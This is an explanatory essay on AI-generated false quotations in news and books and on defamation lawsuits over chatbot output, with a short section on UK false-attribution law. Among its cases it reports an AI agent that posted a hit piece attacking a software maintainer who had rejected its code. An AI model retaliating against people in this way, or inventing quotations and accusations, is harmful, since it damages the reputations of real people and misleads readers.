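People who are quoted can't always tell at once whether they said the words either. In May 2026 the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. A week later, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in it. Rosenbaum thought one came from *Artificial Unintelligence* by Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University. The words are not in her book, and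 Broussard said they were either a hallucination or a misattribution. In fact she had said them in a 2023 radio interview.

### How invented quotations get into print

A model writes a quotation the same way it writes a reference. Even when it has the original text, it may reword a passage, especially if the user asked for a summary. Without the original, it produces something a person in the speaker's position might plausibly say. Once a writer pastes the result into her notes, it looks the same as a sentence she copied from the source.

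In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations, attributed to Scott Shambaugh's blog, that he had never written. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, a model set up to act online by itself. A blog post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website, and Ars Technica covered the incident. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools.

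Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, gave an explanation compatible with this guess. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards was working from bed with a fever and trying out a tool meant to extract verbatim passages. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of exact quotes.

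The New York Times made a similar mistake two months later, in an article on Canadian politics. Its Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find the latest public remarks by Conservative Party leader Pierre Poilievre. According to the newspaper's statement, reported in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotations but was the tool's own summary of his views. A link to a real video makes the text beside it more convincing, but the reporter would have had to watch the video to find the error.

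Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper group Mediahuis in Ireland, later became the group's fellow for journalism and society. He worked from AI summaries of long reports when writing his newsletter, which some of the group's newspapers also published. The Dutch newspaper NRC, which he once edited, found quotations in 15 of his 53 posts that were not in the sources he gave for them. The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) reports that seven of the people quoted said they had not made the statements in those sources or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. NRC checked the posts because one of its journalists already had doubts, so the share with such quotations doesn't show how often other writers do this.

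Vandermeersch said he should have presented the sentences as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the tools produced whole quotations that he failed to check, or whether he added quotation marks to their summaries of people's views. The latter would break a more basic rule of journalism.

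Emily Bell, a Columbia University professor and one of the people misquoted, denies that these quotations were paraphrases. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she describes Vandermeersch's post about an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* on the future of journalism. He quoted eight people in the post, none of whom appeared in the project in the way he described. Bell co-hosts the project's podcast, but she could not find her supposed remark there or anywhere else. At least in this post, there seem to have been no original remarks to paraphrase.

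Rosenbaum's case adds the risk that AI will alter accurate quotations during editing. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for research and to refine his language, and he writes that AI "fixed" some quotations. If so, a quotation could have been accurate in the first draft and wrong in the last, and checking it early would not have helped. This could explain a quotation that was half genuine, but it is less likely to explain two that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says are wrong and do not appear in the book he cited.

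The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. According to Rosenbaum, the dead links and false DOIs were easy to catch, but some of the errors that read smoothly survived. Editors often miss such errors because they are better at finding sentences that look wrong. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, reports about 20 fabricated quotations and says that some 30 people had worked on the book. This count may differ from Rosenbaum's because his includes genuine remarks credited to the wrong source, like Broussard's.

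### What the speakers objected to

The invented quotation attributed to Bell was a slogan about "immersive understanding" being the next frontier of journalism. She told NRC she hoped she had never said it, because it made her sound like an idiot. The technology journalist Kara Swisher told The New York Times that she had never said the solemn lines about AI and morality attributed to her in Rosenbaum's book, and complained more bluntly that they made her sound stuffy. Barrett objected on scientific grounds, because the book had her describing emotions as more than reactions to truth, when in her view they are not reactions at all.

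The invented quotation changed Poilievre's policy as well as his tone. Press Gazette's *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), a running list of such cases, gives both versions. In the invented one, he called the members of parliament who had left his party "turncoats" and demanded that they resign that night and stand for election again. In the speech that the paper now quotes, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties. A voter could easily support one of these ideas and not the other.

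The US Supreme Court dealt with the harm of false quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a magazine profile by Janet Malcolm, who had recorded more than forty hours of interviews with him. He said several passages in quotation marks were not what he had told her and had damaged his reputation.

According to the Court, an invented quotation can injure someone by attributing a false statement of fact to him, for example if a reporter quotes an official as admitting to a conviction he does not have. It can also injure him by suggesting a bad character trait or an attitude he does not hold, even if the statement itself is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had invented it, it could have harmed Lennon even if the comparison was accurate, because people would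 have thought less of him for saying it.

The Supreme Court then held that an altered quotation counts as false if the change materially alters the meaning. It rejected Masson's argument that any alteration beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count, and also the appeals court's view that an altered quotation is protected if it is a rational interpretation of what the speaker said. For instance, Masson had said on tape that he "just liked" a name he adopted, while Malcolm quoted him as saying that it sounded better, and the Court found no material difference. It let his claims over the other five disputed passages go forward. As a public figure, Masson also had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In 1994 a jury found for Malcolm.

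By this reasoning, the Poilievre misquotation is serious because it changes both what he proposed and how he spoke about former colleagues. Barrett's is also serious because other psychologists could think she made a mistake in her own field. The Bell and Swisher quotations fit the Court's point about attitude and manner, although being made to sound pompous is a slight injury and might well not support a lawsuit. A writer also could not escape liability just by arguing that the model's wording was a reasonable reading of the speaker's views.

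In Masson's case, unlike most of these, the judges could compare Malcolm's article with a tape. When a model invents a remark, there is no original, so a court would presumably have to look at what the person quoted has said on other occasions.

### A quotation the speaker agrees with

Rosenbaum also quoted Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University who studies attacks on truth. The first part of the quotation was genuine, but the second, about using falsehood to "displace truth as a societal value", was not. McIntyre told The New York Times that the ideas in the passages it had flagged were "concordant with my work". He found only the phrase "societal value" odd, and thought the sentence would probably be acceptable as a description of his work without the quotation marks.

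He would have a weak case under *Masson*, because the invented words make no false claim about him and suggest no attitude that he rejects. If they convey roughly what he has said elsewhere, the change in meaning is not material.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist whom Rosenbaum interviewed for the book, has suggested that when AI mixes and matches quotations, it might produce "something that effectively is the truth", according to MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026). His suggestion has some merit. A model that has learned from a scholar's books may well produce a sentence she would accept, and it might even be clearer than her own.

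A quotation is evidence that someone chose to say something. When Rosenbaum quotes McIntyre in support of an argument, readers assume that a specialist put the point in those words. If a model wrote them, McIntyre has contributed nothing to the argument, even if he agrees with it. Readers are equally misled whether or not he minds being misquoted.

The invention could harm McIntyre too, because philosophers argue over exact wording. A critic could reasonably ask him to defend the claim that truth is a "societal value", which he has never, to his knowledge, made in those terms. Invented quotations that the speaker agrees with are also harder to catch, because the speaker has less reason to protest. McIntyre suggests removing the quotation marks, which takes the writer almost no effort and shows the reader accurately whose words these are. So it makes sense for publishers to apply a stricter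 rule than the one in *Masson*, and treat any invented quotation as an error even when nobody could sue over it.

### Real organisations with invented staff

In a June 2026 post reprinted on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, named five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. EFF tried to reach the site and got no answer, and the site then published an article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director. EFF could not say for certain that the site used AI, though these experts resemble the invented ones that Brzozowski and Chung studied.

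The EFF experts quoted here are invented, so the harm falls on the organisation. EFF says that false quotations misstating its positions damage the trust that the public and serious news outlets have in it. A reader who disagrees with an invented expert will blame EFF, and a reporter who asks to interview the expert and learns that the person doesn't exist may blame EFF too.

Such quotations are easier to disprove than Bell's, because EFF knows who works there and doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. A false quotation from a real EFF lawyer would do both kinds of harm, because she would have to answer for the words and EFF for the position. An invented employee can also share a real person's name. The supposed executive director was called Jared Cohen, and a real Jared Cohen, well known in technology policy, founded Google's unit Jigsaw. Someone who searched for the name could easily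 connect the two.

A chatbot's answer can also be mistaken for an organisation's view. In the essay explaining his errors, Rosenbaum says he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he printed its reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit correctly names the program that wrote the sentence, but the reply is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

### How publishers corrected the record

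| Where the quotations appeared | How long they stood | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | A few hours | The site removed the article, posted an editor's note and apologised to Shambaugh | An archived copy |
| The New York Times | 17 days | The paper replaced the quotation online and added a note | The printed page |
| Vandermeersch's articles | Months, for at least two of them | Mediahuis removed eight articles from the Irish Independent's website and app | Any copies made before then |
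| *The Future of Truth* | Until a revised edition in autumn 2026 | Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page check | Copies of the first edition |

How quickly a false quotation was corrected depended mostly on whether someone acted on the first warning. The day after the Times published the Poilievre quotation, a reader who had looked for it in Poilievre's March speeches and not found it asked the reporter about it on the social network Bluesky. The paper told Cyca that the correction took so long because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. By the time it was corrected, the quotation had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that Vandermeersch, by contrast, had known for months that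 two articles contained false quotations and left them uncorrected.

Cyca argues that newspapers drop freelancers over AI errors and go easy on powerful staff. The contrast between the reading list's writer and the Times bureau chief supports her argument, but Ars Technica dismissed Edwards, a senior reporter, and Mediahuis suspended a former chief executive. In any case, punishing the writer does little for the people misquoted, who mainly need readers to learn that they never said those words.

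Scholarly journals are usually slower to correct errors, but they keep a better record of them. A journal that retracts a paper normally keeps it online, marks it as retracted and links it to a notice explaining why. Ars Technica took its whole article down instead, and two days later the old link led to an error page, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A reader who returned to the article would have learned nothing about the false quotations, because the editor's frank note was on a different page.

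The Times's correction was better in this respect, because the article now contains both a real quotation and an explanation. In the note, which Willison (2026) quotes, the Times also states that Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" in the April speech, so a reader who remembers the word can tell that it was part of the error. For the person misquoted, a correction like this within hours would be better than either the Times's delay or Ars Technica's empty page.

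Books are harder to correct. In the revised edition, Rosenbaum quotes Swisher correctly, and he texted her to confirm the wording. But copies of the first edition that people already own still contain the invented lines, with no warning. *Wired* retracted an excerpt because, according to AI Directory, it could not establish how much of the text AI had written. The retraction gives readers reason to distrust the excerpt, but it does not clear any of the people quoted in the book.

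A correction also can't reach everyone who has repeated a quotation. Databases can pass a journal's notice on to people who cite the paper, but an outlet that copied a sentence from a news article gets no alert. One advantage of having no index of quotations is that a false one doesn't add to anybody's citation count. Exposing a false quotation also means printing it again. Shambaugh reproduced one of the quotations falsely attributed to him on his blog to show what had happened, clearly labelled it as a misquotation, and linked to the archived article. A careful reader will see the label, but Volokh's experience with Google's AI summary suggests that a search tool may not take it into account.

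## Defamation suits in the United States

An invented source can do more harm when it supports an accusation. In spring 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and asked for examples with newspaper quotations. In one example, ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University, and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article. The accusation was false and the article did not exist. ChatGPT also named the wrong university as Turley's employer.

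In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google about a similar answer. Google's Gemma model had generated a false accusation that she committed a sexual offence, with links to supposed news coverage that led to error pages or unrelated stories. Google replied that it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and withdrew it from AI Studio, its website for software developers.

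People often judge a rumour by whether a reputable outlet has reported it, so an answer that cites an invented *Washington Post* article makes the accusation more believable and adds a second falsehood. Blackburn called the Gemma answer defamation, but under US law a false and damaging answer is not enough to win a case.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff must show a false statement of fact about her, publication to someone else, fault by the defendant, and harm to her reputation. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, applies each of these elements to AI models.

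Falsity is usually easy to prove, because a defendant can hardly argue that an invented court case took place. But the plaintiff must also show that a reader would reasonably take the statement as fact and that it would damage her reputation, so she can't sue over an obvious joke or a false report that she won a prize. Developers argue that people who know about hallucinations treat a chatbot's answer as something to check rather than as fact.

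In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the plaintiff, so showing it to a single chatbot user may be enough if the court treats the company behind the chatbot as the speaker. A plaintiff who can point only to the chatbot's answer to their own question has not yet shown publication.

The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not refer to spite. The Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual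 "more likely than not". Someone prominent in a single controversy may count as a public figure only for statements on that subject.

Harm can include lost customers or work and, in some states, emotional distress. Many states also presume harm when the statement accuses someone of a crime, a rule called defamation per se. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cautions that on matters of public concern, even a private plaintiff may need to prove actual malice to benefit from the presumption.

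### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit, according to a brief filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint, the document that opens a case.

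According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl then pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the complaint and asked for another summary, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read the document. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary of a case about embezzlement. It falsely identified the accused as Mark Walters, a radio host, and described him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. The real suit did not involve Walters or any missing money, which Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half.

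Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court rejected the company's motion to dismiss in January 2024 without explaining why. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called the information "obviously erroneous" and stressed that Riehl had checked it immediately. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, on three grounds.

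Cason first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff came before the foundation sued. OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Cason also found that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

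Cason then found no evidence of fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when OpenAI knew it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. Walters was also a public figure on gun rights, as a prominent commentator on the subject, so he had to prove actual malice, a higher standard than the negligence he had failed to prove.

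The last ground was the lack of harm. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath, Walters conceded that the answer had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. Courts normally presume that a false accusation of crime causes harm, but his concessions rebutted that presumption. Walters also could not recover punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had never requested a correction, as Georgia law requires.

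Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* harshly criticizes the suit and draws only limited lessons from it. That seems right, because the only reader disbelieved the statement and the plaintiff denied any loss, so the case would probably have failed against a newspaper too. The post also identifies a weakness in Cason's reasoning on fault. She compared OpenAI with the rest of its industry, but a company that size largely sets the industry's standard and will nearly always meet it.

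The warnings in *Walters* were also unusually specific. Riehl saw a warning that ChatGPT could not read the document he wanted summarised, which gave him good reason to distrust any summary of it. A line under every answer stating that AI can make mistakes gives a reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Developers have a fair point that such a line makes some readers more careful, and that they would have less reason to include it if courts ignored it. But if the line were always enough, as the post observes, there would be nothing left to litigate. Someone who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may read the warning, believe the answer anyway, and never mention it to the tenant.

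### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 false statements that he says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record he does not have and complaints by an ex-wife who does not exist. He also says the tools cited invented sources. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

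Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July. At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could then win. Delaware's standard is especially easy to meet, because success only has to be possible, not probable. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore decides neither that question nor whether Google defamed Starbuck.

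Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the claims as concerning Bard, Google's first chatbot. Starbuck's complaints to Google began with Bard in 2023, but the 22 statements he is suing over came long after Google merged Bard into Gemini.

Google's best argument concerned publication. Starbuck had not given the prompts behind the 22 answers or named anyone they misled, and Google called his claims a "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", according to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*. If he pressed the model until it produced these statements and no third party read them, he should lose, because they did not harm his reputation.

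Adams could not assume that it had happened that way. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had seen false statements, and that two people had approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. One of them seemed to believe, falsely, that Starbuck had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name these people yet. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that they would eventually have to testify and that finding them might be a problem.

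Google also relied on *Walters*, without success. Adams noted that Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence, including the warnings Riehl had received, whereas nobody had yet shown what warnings people saw when they asked about Starbuck. Delaware law also differs in that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

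Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damages. Adams found that Starbuck had alleged enough harm even under that law, because it counts emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck had said he feared that someone might attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit, and he said the FBI was investigating death threats against him.

### A chatbot's account of its own design

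Two of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's own output. One is that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The other is that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe that the AI constantly makes things up about him but was accurate here.

Adams said the second statement would count against Google only if the AI could examine its own design, know from this that Google had built it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before either side had produced evidence about how the system works. She treated the user count the same way, inferring from it that at least some people other than Starbuck had read the 22 statements.

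When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh took the opposite view on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). He called the model's statements about itself red herrings that are neither admissions by Google nor even evidence of the facts. His argument about what they prove is much stronger, because a model generates its account of itself like any other text. It has no access to a count of other users' conversations unless the developer provides it.

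Adams relied not only on the chatbot's statements but also on Starbuck's complaints to Google and on the invented sources, which courts have long accepted as a sign of actual malice. Her approach is therefore less likely than it sounds to let any plaintiff get past a motion to dismiss by prompting a chatbot to produce an admission. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, describe Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive, and federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. If the suit continues, Google's logs and design documents should show whether either of the chatbot's statements is true, so nobody will have to rely on the chatbot for that.

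### Whether anyone at the company knew

Actual malice is the hardest element for most of these plaintiffs. A newspaper article has a writer who either believed it or didn't, but nobody at Google or OpenAI writes a model's answer or reads it before the user does. The company knows that some of its model's answers will be false, but not that a particular answer is false. Similarly, an editor who expects a few errors in every edition has not knowingly printed any of them. Quinn Emanuel also doubts that it makes sense to say a model itself "knew" whether its next word was true.

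This is harder still when the defendant is a company. Adams explained that a plaintiff must eventually prove the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication. The plaintiff can't combine what one employee knew with what another did.

The argument is strong until a person tells the company that a specific statement about her is false. After that, someone there may know it too. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), written by two lawyers at White & Case, predicts that courts will probably treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. This would help prove fault in a suit that already has the other elements, but it would not create a general duty to respond to complaints, which some people have proposed.

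Quinn Emanuel raises the difficulty that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication. If a newspaper prints an error on Monday and learns of it on Tuesday, it did not print the error knowingly. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so if it repeats an error after the company has learned of it, that answer is arguably a new publication made with that knowledge.

Starbuck's timeline fits this theory. He first complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. He later sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or after 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he says that all 22 statements came after that. Google objected that he had not revealed what the letters said, and that its engineers, not its lawyers, control the output. Adams allowed the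 claim anyway because the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people. Volokh, too, thought that ignoring such a warning might establish actual malice.

The contents of the letters will matter a great deal, because a warning that Gemini falsely connects Starbuck with the Capitol attack does not put Google on notice that Gemini will later invent a shooting. Google could correct the first falsehood promptly and still produce the second, and it would be harsh to say it did so knowingly. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority requiring a complaint to include this, but a jury would presumably want to hear about it.

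### *Keene v. Google* and repeated warnings

James Keene's suit may test the point better, because he says that one false statement reappeared after he reported it. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025, Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results) stated that he was serving a life sentence for murder. The summaries credited part of this to Wikipedia, but Keene says the Wikipedia article did not contain it. The series is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a fellow prisoner suspected of several murders, so the model may have mixed up the two men.

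Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene complained to Google on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June. He says Google apologised privately and described the statements as an unknown error by its AI platform. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again contained the claim that he was serving a life sentence, this time with the name of the town.

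If Keene can prove that sequence, Google can't easily claim that nobody knew the statement was wrong. The apology would show that a person had read the complaint and accepted the error more than a year before the same claim reappeared. Google could still show that it had tried to fix the problem and failed, which looks more like negligence than actual malice. The difference matters because the case treats Keene as a limited public figure, who would have to prove actual malice.

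Google's main defence was that AI Overviews do not state facts. It argued in a January 2026 reply brief that ordinary users would not take them as statements of fact, given the disclaimers, according to Mealey's in *Google* (2026). This goes further than *Walters*, which concerned one experienced user whom ChatGPT had warned about the specific request. People who search for a name on Google often have not chosen to consult an AI model, and they see the summary first. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 because the two sides disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared.

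Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October and added statements from as late as 28 September. The new statements provide weaker support for a claim based on notice. Several concern drug or gun dealing, not a life sentence, so his 2025 complaints would not have given Google notice of them unless those complaints covered more than murder. He seeks at least $2.5 million in one part of the amended complaint and apparently $250 million in another. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

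### Measurable losses and cases settled in private

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees, alleges in *LTL LED v. Google* that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The sources cited beside the statement did not support it. Unlike Walters, the company says it lost business, because customers saw the statement and cancelled contracts.

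These readers apparently believed what they read and acted on it, so Wolf River's claim avoids the weakness that defeated Walters's. If the court treats the company as a private plaintiff, it may only have to prove negligence. The size of the claim is harder to defend. Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the damages claimed at $110 million to $210 million, over a hundred times the documented losses. A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

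Jeffery Battle's case shows that a model can defame someone by combining true statements about different people. Microsoft's Bing used the word "however" to link a true description of Battle, who teaches about aerospace, to a true account of the conviction of Jeffrey Battle, a different man. Battle sued for $25 million in 2023, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Other plaintiffs may therefore learn nothing from the outcome.

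Starbuck's earlier suit, against Meta, also ended without a ruling on the merits. He sued in April 2025 because Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol attack, and he said the company had ignored repeated warnings. The two sides settled in August on undisclosed terms, and Meta reportedly took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement suggests that warnings can give a plaintiff some leverage, but it is poor evidence about the law because Meta may have wanted to avoid a long lawsuit with a well-known campaigner.

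| Case | False statement | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Another man's conviction | Arbitration ordered, October 2024 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Part in the Capitol attack | Settlement, August 2025 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | A suit by the attorney general | Return to state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assault and other crimes | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
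| *Keene v. Google* | Life sentence for murder | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

According to techyes, The Wall Street Journal noted in autumn 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot. None of the rulings described here has awarded any since. But only *Walters* has produced a judgment on the evidence, so the lack of awards is weak evidence of how a stronger claim would do.

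### Why Section 230 may not protect generated text

If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Courts have usually applied this protection even when the service knew that a post was false. If the protection also covered generated text, Starbuck's letters and Keene's complaints would make no difference.

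The dispute over Section 230 is about who provides the information in a model's answer. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. When Google shows a sentence copied from a newspaper's website, the newspaper provided it. When a model invents an attorney general's lawsuit that none of the cited pages mentions, it is hard to identify a provider other than the company behind the model. Volokh and Bambauer conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, and the White & Case lawyers also distinguish hosting other people's words from generating new ones.

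A developer could argue that its model only recombines what other people have written, at a user's request. This argument has some merit when an AI summary faithfully repeats a falsehood from a web page. A search engine that quoted the same page would be protected, and it seems odd for protection to depend on whether the software copied the sentence or rephrased it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes a related debate about social media companies, which began by relaying posts in order but came to act more like publishers as they selected what people saw. The argument is weak when the accusation is wholly invented, because nobody whose writing the model learned from made that accusation.

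Courts have not settled whether Section 230 applies to AI output, according to Quinn Emanuel, and Google did not include it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit. The closest ruling so far may be *Bouck*, a case against a social media platform. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The early ruling binds no other court, and an appeals court may still reject it.

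### A sound paper credited to the wrong scholar

Most of the people in earlier sections have a much weaker claim than Starbuck or Keene. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a real epidemiologist who works on teenage anxiety wrote a careful study of it for a good journal, but the study does not exist. Something similar happened to Katherine Keyes, although nobody has established that a model produced the reference in her case.

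If an AI model gives a student a reference that wrongly names a woman as the author of a work, her lawyer could prove that the reference is false. It is also a statement of fact, and it counts as published because the student is someone other than the plaintiff. She can therefore establish these elements of defamation unless Section 230 or a disclaimer prevents it.

A defamation claim over a false attribution usually fails because the attribution isn't defamatory. Crediting an epidemiologist with a careful study she didn't write doesn't harm her reputation, and may raise it. It doesn't matter that she resents the error or that it adds a false entry to her record. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Masson* supports the same conclusion, since an invented quotation is defamatory only if it makes the supposed speaker look worse.

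The strength of a defamation claim could depend on what the paper says. Robert Berman has a better argument than Keyes because the study falsely credited to him seemed to support the case against the vaccine preservative thimerosal. Colleagues might think he is a careless scientist or an ally of the anti-vaccine movement. Judge Jordan could argue something similar about a page of legal gibberish under his name. Each would still need a reader who drew that conclusion from the false reference, and would have to sue whoever was responsible for it.

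A scholar might also argue that an invented title makes her look as if she had padded her list of publications, as Sandvik feared. A false accusation of academic fraud can be defamatory, but the chatbot's output states only that she wrote the paper. A reader would suspect her only after finding that the paper is missing and blaming her instead of the model. A court might accept that inference in an extreme case, such as dozens of false titles attributed to a junior researcher, but it would have to go well beyond the statement itself.

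People left out of a reference that credits the wrong authors have an even weaker claim, because defamation requires a statement about the plaintiff. *Programming Is Hard* has six authors, and none of them appears in the false reference. They have lost credit for their work, but nobody has said anything false about their character or conduct.

The epidemiologist would also have difficulty proving fault and harm. The developer has probably never heard of her before she sues, and if she is well known for her work on teenage anxiety, it may argue that she is a public figure on the subject and has to show actual malice. She would need to show an identifiable injury, but people falsely credited with papers have mostly reported annoyance and lost time. Suing is also very expensive. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms in *Walters*, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog.

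The epidemiologist might have a slightly better case against the person who printed the reference. Quinn Emanuel observes that anyone who republishes a model's falsehood can also be liable, and that the saved prompts and answers may show what the user had reason to doubt. An author who cited a paper without opening it would have trouble explaining that record. But the reference, if anything, still praises her, so this suit has the same flaw.

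A researcher wrongly credited with a good paper could complain to the developer. If the model kept crediting her, she could show that the company knew the reference was false, which is the part Starbuck and Keene find hardest to prove. Her defamation claim would still fail, because being credited with a good paper would not harm her reputation.

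## Other legal claims and other countries

Section 84 of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives people the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as its author. The person named does not have to be a writer or prove that the attribution harmed her reputation, so the right also protects someone wrongly credited with a good paper.

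### The British right against false attribution

An attribution is any express or implied statement about who the author of a work is. A literary work can be almost any text, and it probably doesn't have to be protected by copyright. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives the right to be identified as an author only to the author of a "copyright" work, but section 84, in the same chapter, does not contain that word. A text by a language model could therefore count as a work even if a court decided that it had no copyright.

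Whether the defendant has to know that the attribution is false depends on what he did:

- Someone who issues copies of the work to the public is liable even if he honestly believed the attribution.
- Someone who performs the work in public or communicates it to the public, for example online, is liable only if he knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false.
- A business that possesses, sells or distributes copies is liable on the same condition.

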